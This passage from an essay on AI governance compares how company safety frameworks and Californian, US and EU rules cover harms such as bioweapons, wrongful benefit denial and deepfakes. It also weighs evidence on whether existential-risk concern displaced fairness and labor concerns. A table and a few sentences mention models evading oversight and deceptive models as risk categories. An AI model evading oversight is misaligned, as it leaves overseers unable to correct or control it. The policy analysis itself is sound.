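The Act's rules on risky uses protect people when institutions use AI to help make ordinary decisions about them, such as who gets public benefits or a job. Developers of these systems must check their data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. A person can complain to a national authority and ask the agency or employer to explain the AI's role in a decision. The Act also requires labels on deepfakes, but a label doesn't help much when a man threatens to send fake nude pictures of his former partner to her employer.

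The rules on models began to apply in August 2025. The rules on risky uses were due to apply a year later, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of them by up to 16 months.

### Five harms under seven texts

The table shows how the three company frameworks and the four public texts cover the same five cases. "Absent" means the text gives nobody a specific duty to prevent the harm, though the company or government may deal with it elsewhere.

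| | Help with a biological weapon | Model evading oversight | Wrongful denial of benefits | Deepfake abuse | Mass job loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Covered | Covered | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Covered | Partly, mainly as a research topic | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Google DeepMind | Covered | Covered | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Blueprint (not binding) | Partly, as foreseeable misuse | Absent | Covered | Covered | Absent |
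| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Covered | Covered | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| SB 53 | Covered | Covered | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| EU AI Act (2024) and code | Covered | Covered | Covered | Partly, through labels | Absent |

Anthropic says that its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society deal with other risks. A usage policy mostly restricts what customers may do, whereas a threshold in a safety framework sets out what the company must do before it releases a model.

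### "Whose Safety?" on discrimination

Silva and Oduro observe in *Whose Safety?* that most company frameworks have no threshold for racial harm. A model could perform much worse for Black users, or disadvantage them in housing or criminal justice, without triggering any safeguard. They found two exceptions. The framework of the chip company NVIDIA includes "unlawful discrimination at scale", which triggers mandatory review by an independent ethics committee. The framework of Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, includes discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. These exceptions show that such policies can cover discrimination. Cohere may pay attention to it partly because its customers can be liable for discrimination.

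Silva and Oduro argue that company frameworks determine which tests researchers build, and therefore which research gets funded and published. Among the 69,290 conference papers they sorted, the share on safety rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, overtaking the share on ethics, which stayed between 5 and 7 percent. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

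The same data cast doubt on the frameworks' influence. Only 28 of the safety papers were mainly about the subjects closest to what the companies promise to watch for: biological risk, tests for dangerous capabilities, deceptive models and ways of controlling them. If the frameworks directed conference research, these subjects should be common. Researchers may publish such work elsewhere, such as in company reports or on LessWrong, but then the conference papers are a poor guide to what the frameworks encourage.

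Several of the papers show that filters for toxic language, which companies use to make models safer, harm speakers of African American English. Their abstracts describe this as a problem of ethics, even though a safety measure caused it. A company that considers only the risks of weapons and loss of control could install such a filter without checking whose speech it blocks.

### Testing the case for narrow thresholds

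Supporters of narrow definitions argue that they make duties clear. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, stressed that the bill would not apply to a company that spent less than $100 million on training a model. A commenter on the guide's LessWrong copy imagines a governor who wants to shut down Elon Musk's chatbot Grok over its political posts. The attorney general has to refuse because the law covers mass casualties, not rude messages. The worry about political misuse is reasonable, since the Trump administration was soon using "bias" to mean a model's political slant. A law against "harmful AI" would give officials much more room for such reinterpretation.

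A threshold doesn't have to be high to be clear, though. NIST can measure how often a face recognition program confuses two people of the same race, and a law could set a limit for that error rate. "Expert-level assistance" with a weapon is harder to measure, and "severe harm" in Google DeepMind's policy is even vaguer.

OpenAI gives a second reason, that a high bar ensures the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. This is persuasive for a pandemic, which could kill millions before anyone could respond. But SB 53 measures the size of a single incident, and many small wrongs can add up to a large one, as they did in Australia's Robodebt scheme. From 2015 the government looked for people who had been overpaid benefits, using software that spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for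 six months appeared to have earned A$1,000 every two weeks all year, and so to owe money. In 2021 a judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

That was well over a billion US dollars. If a frontier model made the same mistake in California, SB 53 would almost certainly not apply, because the losses would come from thousands of separate decisions. The model would not have built a weapon or escaped anyone's control either, and the debts would count as theft only if there had been an intention to steal.

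The remaining defense is that other laws cover the rest. SB 53 leaves existing legal duties in place, and Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) counts more than a dozen AI laws that the state enacted that year. The defense is fairly strong for deepfake abuse, where a specific law probably helps victims more than a line in a company's safety framework would. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish real or fake intimate images of people without their consent, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.

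The defense is only partly right about benefits. Since 1970, American states have had to offer a hearing before they cut off someone's welfare payments. A hearing can correct an individual mistake, but the person has to know that something is wrong and be able to challenge a computer's calculation. The hearing also comes after the agency has started using the software, whereas SB 53 requires large developers to assess the risk of catastrophes before release.

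The defense fails for mass job loss, because federal law requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff but doesn't limit layoffs or help graduates whom nobody hires. Unions had some influence on SB 53. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* names the Service Employees International Union among the bill's supporters. The law reserves three of the 14 seats for labor in a group that would plan a public computing center, but it gives unions no say over when a company may automate its work.

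Supporters of narrow thresholds are right that a rule about biological weapons shouldn't also have to address unemployment, but that doesn't justify leaving other harms without rules. The European Union put separate duties for powerful models and for benefits offices in the same law, though the Commission later proposed delaying the duties for uses such as benefits.

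## Did existential risk displace the other concerns?

The five main framings disagree about who gets hurt, what causes the harm and who should deal with it:

| Framing | Harm | Victim | Cause | Remedy | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Extinction, or permanent loss of humanity's potential | Everyone, including people not yet born | A capable machine with the wrong goal, or in the wrong hands | Alignment research, limits on dangerous models | Research nonprofits, AI companies, donors such as Coefficient Giving |
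| Fairness | Wrongful arrest, a refused job or loan | Groups that already face discrimination | Biased data, and institutions that act on the results | Audits, appeals, sometimes a ban | The FAccT conference, civil rights law, foundations such as Ford |
| Security | Cyberattacks, weapons, foreign influence | The state and the public | Criminals and rival states | Testing, secrecy, export controls | The renamed British and American institutes, intelligence agencies |
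| Labor | Lost jobs, lower pay, traumatic work | Workers, and people nobody hires | Employers' decisions | Bargaining, contracts, taxation | Unions, labor ministries |
| System safety | Death, injury, damage to property or nature | Users and bystanders | Faulty design and poor management | Hazard analysis, backup protection, incident reports | Standards bodies, accident investigators |

One framing can displace another only if both depend on the same money, attention or authority. Unions are funded by their members' dues and bargain under labor law, so a grant for alignment research takes nothing from them directly. Fairness researchers are more exposed because they publish at the same machine learning conferences as alignment researchers, look for jobs at the same companies and advise the same officials.

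Other concerns can also lose ground for reasons unrelated to existential risk. Concern about labor did in the late 1960s, when unemployment fell, and fairness research did at Google, when Gebru's paper criticized the company's own line of products.

The accusation that talk of extinction distracts from present harms became common in 2023. That year the editors of *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that critics need evidence that talk of extinction caused something, such as more hype and investment, and that this in turn drew effort away from present harms. ChatGPT may instead have attracted the investment, which then made people afraid. The paper concedes that executives who resist regulation while promoting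 self-regulation may distract from present harms.

### Public attention

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the accusation on 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran them between February and June 2024, two with Americans and one with both Americans and Britons. Some participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in subject.

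Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed these ratings. The last column gives the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
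|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

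Reading about extinction made people take extinction more seriously but did not reliably make them take present harms less seriously. The result closest to distraction was the 0.42-point drop in the second study, which narrowly missed statistical significance at the 0.05 level. The drop did not recur in the larger third study, and the average across the two studies was a drop of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. Participants in the third study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

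By 2024, however, even the control group had lived through a year of headlines about extinction. If those headlines had already lowered concern about bias, they would have lowered it in every group, and the experiments could not have detected it. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas an editor with room for one story about AI has to choose, as does a parliamentary committee with time for one inquiry. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise accepts the result for individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

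Counts of news coverage more closely reflect what editors choose to publish. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to summarize the harms described in 42,853 English-language articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Societal risks accounted for about half of the harms, and existential risks for about 7 percent.

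*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same researchers, sorted 31,252 articles from six countries using a different classification. Socioeconomic and environmental risks received the most coverage. Failures of AI systems themselves, a category that includes AI pursuing its own goals, were among the least covered. Right-leaning American outlets wrote most about misuse, while left-leaning ones wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental risks.

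Both samples come from the same database and period, so the second does not independently confirm the first. In the larger study, the researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had selected, because of paywalls and missing pages. A single total for nearly three years can't show whether coverage of bias fell when coverage of extinction rose in the spring of 2023, which would require monthly counts.

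There is less evidence about legislatures. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers. But the near-term security risks the Lords listed were cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation, which are closer to the security framing than to fairness.

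Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and advocacy organizations and want the public to worry about AI, argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilized people for long. They found that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. On the available evidence, existential risk did not displace the public's other concerns, and it never dominated the news.

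### Money

AI safety funders spend far more than the Humanity AI foundations, but some fairness organizations received larger grants after warnings of extinction became prominent. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years. Ford's 2021 grant to the league was $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount rose from $114,000 to about $443,000. Ford's support for Gebru's institute, DAIR, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year.

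Two recipients are too few to prove much, and Ford may have started assessing both grants before the spring of 2023. It might also have given them more if AI safety had been less prominent. Nobody can observe that, but most of the safety money came from donors who chose AI using effective altruism's ranking of causes. If they had not chosen AI, they would more likely have funded work on pandemics or global health than audits of hiring software.

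Displacement is more plausible within company budgets, since a company that employs researchers on both existential risk and other concerns can move posts from one team to the other. Companies rarely publish what these teams cost, so such displacement remains possible but unproven.

### Research

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics collaborate less than the overlap between their subjects would suggest. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for keywords typical of safety or ethics. They then used a language model to check the matches, which left 6,442 papers. In 83.1 percent of the coauthor pairs, both researchers came from the same field, compared with roughly half if they had chosen partners without regard to field.

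That figure makes the fields look more separate than they are. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 percent had work that matched keywords from both fields, and the calculation seems to leave them out. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5 percent of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2 percent of ethics researchers' collaborations stay within their own field. For every 100 collaborations between the fields, those rates imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 collaborations, or 83.1 percent, are within a field. That total includes no collaborations with authors whose work matched both fields.

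Roytburg and Miller's other measures suggest a real but modest gap between safety and ethics researchers. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors that connect a researcher in one field with a researcher in the other, and the best-connected 1 percent of authors appeared in 58 percent of these chains. The figure was still 52.9 percent when they shuffled the field labels at random, so most of this concentration reflects how scientists collaborate in general. Chains of up to five steps connect 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 percent after shuffling.

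*AI Safety for Everyone*, by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, examined which risks AI safety papers studied. They searched two databases for AI papers that contained forms of the words "safe", "robust" or "align", and found more through 11 influential papers. They ended the search on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, and kept 383 of 2,783 papers. Of the eight types of risk, noisy data and unusual inputs had the most papers, and undesirable behavior, which included existential risk, had the fewest.

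This shows that existential risk had not taken over peer-reviewed research. But the word "robust" brings in a lot of ordinary machine learning research, and the review left out LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and most preprints, where people who worry about extinction often publish. The review therefore can't show how much of the field's thinking was about existential risk.

More recently, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, distinguished four ways in which safety and ethics researchers deal with each other. They had a language model score 3,536 papers for how seriously each takes up the other field's positions and how far it combines the two fields:

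- Radical confrontation means trying to discredit the other side (32 papers).
- Disengagement means leaving the other side's concerns alone (95.4 percent of the papers).
- Compartmentalized coexistence means placing the other field's concerns beside one's own without discussing the disagreements (72 papers).
- Critical bridging means setting out the disagreements while looking for problems to solve together (59 papers).

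Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational (1.48 percent against 0.34 percent). The few papers that seriously engaged with the other field were often about whose values a model should serve. About a fifth of the disengaged papers covered making models robust against attack, but none of the bridging or confrontational papers did.

"Disengagement" is a misleading name for most of what the model counted. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal, but any paper with two low scores received the label. A researcher who studies blurred photographs could receive it without refusing to think about discrimination. The scores are also uncertain, because the researchers' own ratings agreed only modestly with the model's before they read its explanations and revised some of their ratings. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that funding may be a main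 cause of the hostility, but they did not study it.

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what keeps the groups apart. It draws on a survey of 93 researchers and interviews with 17, recruited mainly through a conference meant for both fields. Researchers from different disciplines largely agreed on the severity of four risks, including human extinction and biased decisions, but differed more over methods. Technical researchers valued studies of human participants less than social researchers did, and collaborated across disciplines least often.

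Cost also encourages this division. One researcher said a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had to abandon a $300,000 study of people using AI after losing a grant. A governance researcher complained that even at the joint conference "the safety groups have money and presence". Bo and colleagues relied heavily on people who attend a joint conference, so the divide in the wider community may be larger than they found.

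None of these studies measures displacement, which would require a change over time. Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers does cover several years, and in it the share on ethics held roughly steady while the share on safety rose steeply. The conferences grew, so the number of ethics papers probably grew too. The two fields seem to have coexisted separately. Fairness research might have grown faster if alignment had not attracted so many students, but there is no similar group of conferences without alignment research to compare against.

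### Absorption under the name of safety

Some concerns of fairness researchers have become part of AI safety. Besides official papers from 2023 and 2024, Fearnley and Habli cite a *Science* article by the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Lazar and Nelson argued that making advanced AI safe includes protecting human rights, social justice and democracy.

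On mental wellbeing, Fearnley and Habli cite researchers who want language model safety tests to cover hate speech and sexual content, and others who propose a mental health benchmark. They also cite the European Union's ban on certain manipulative AI systems, which some scholars interpret as protecting general mental health.

Because the meaning of "safety" expanded to include both injustice and existential risk, it is hard to argue that one simply displaced the other. But Fearnley and Habli collected examples without counting how often people use each meaning, so their evidence can't show which is more common.

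They see two benefits in the wider meaning. People who assess a system for many kinds of harm can discover how the harms interact and which trade-offs they are making. And a company whose safety case now mentions only physical injury might have to explain how it protects users' mental health. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

The drawbacks include quarrels among specialists over whose problems count, and what critics call safetywashing, in which a company presents a more capable model as a safer one.

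Absorption has also happened in the other direction, from present harms into existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms of existing AI systems can make other existential risks worse. Someone who puts extinction first would then have a reason to care about disinformation, for example, if it made a nuclear crisis harder to resolve. But this reason covers only harms that make a catastrophe more likely, which a wrongful arrest based on an AI system's false match would hardly do.

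Fairness researchers' remedies have mostly not been adopted. OpenAI, for example, took up their vocabulary but mostly left out their remedies. A safety team that measures bias may still prevent some of it.

### Official remits

Fairness has been displaced most clearly in the official remits of government bodies, though often by security. Both renamed institutes, for example, dropped fairness as they turned to national security. The American center's list of duties also omits loss of control, which one would expect to have become more prominent if existential risk had displaced fairness.

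People who warned about extinction still helped to bring this about by persuading governments to build institutes that test the most powerful models before release. Bias was only a small part of the British institute's plans from the start, which made it easy to drop.

The most direct displacement of one concern by another occurred in the European Union, where the drafters of the code for general-purpose models made addressing discrimination optional but kept addressing loss of control compulsory. The drafts don't show who asked for the change. The displacement was limited to the code, because the AI Act's separate rules on bias remained. The European Commission had proposed those rules in 2021, two years before extinction became a prominent public issue, and legislators kept them when they later added duties for powerful models. This suggests that a concern is harder to displace if it has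 its own place in law before a competing concern becomes prominent.

The United States offers no such test. Congress had passed no general law on biased algorithms before 2023, and the administration that took office in 2025 opposed much of the existing work on fairness and would probably have cut it even if nobody had warned about extinction. Britain would ideally be compared with a similar country that set up a well-funded testing institute without the alarm of 2023, but most of the other institutes grew out of the same series of summits.
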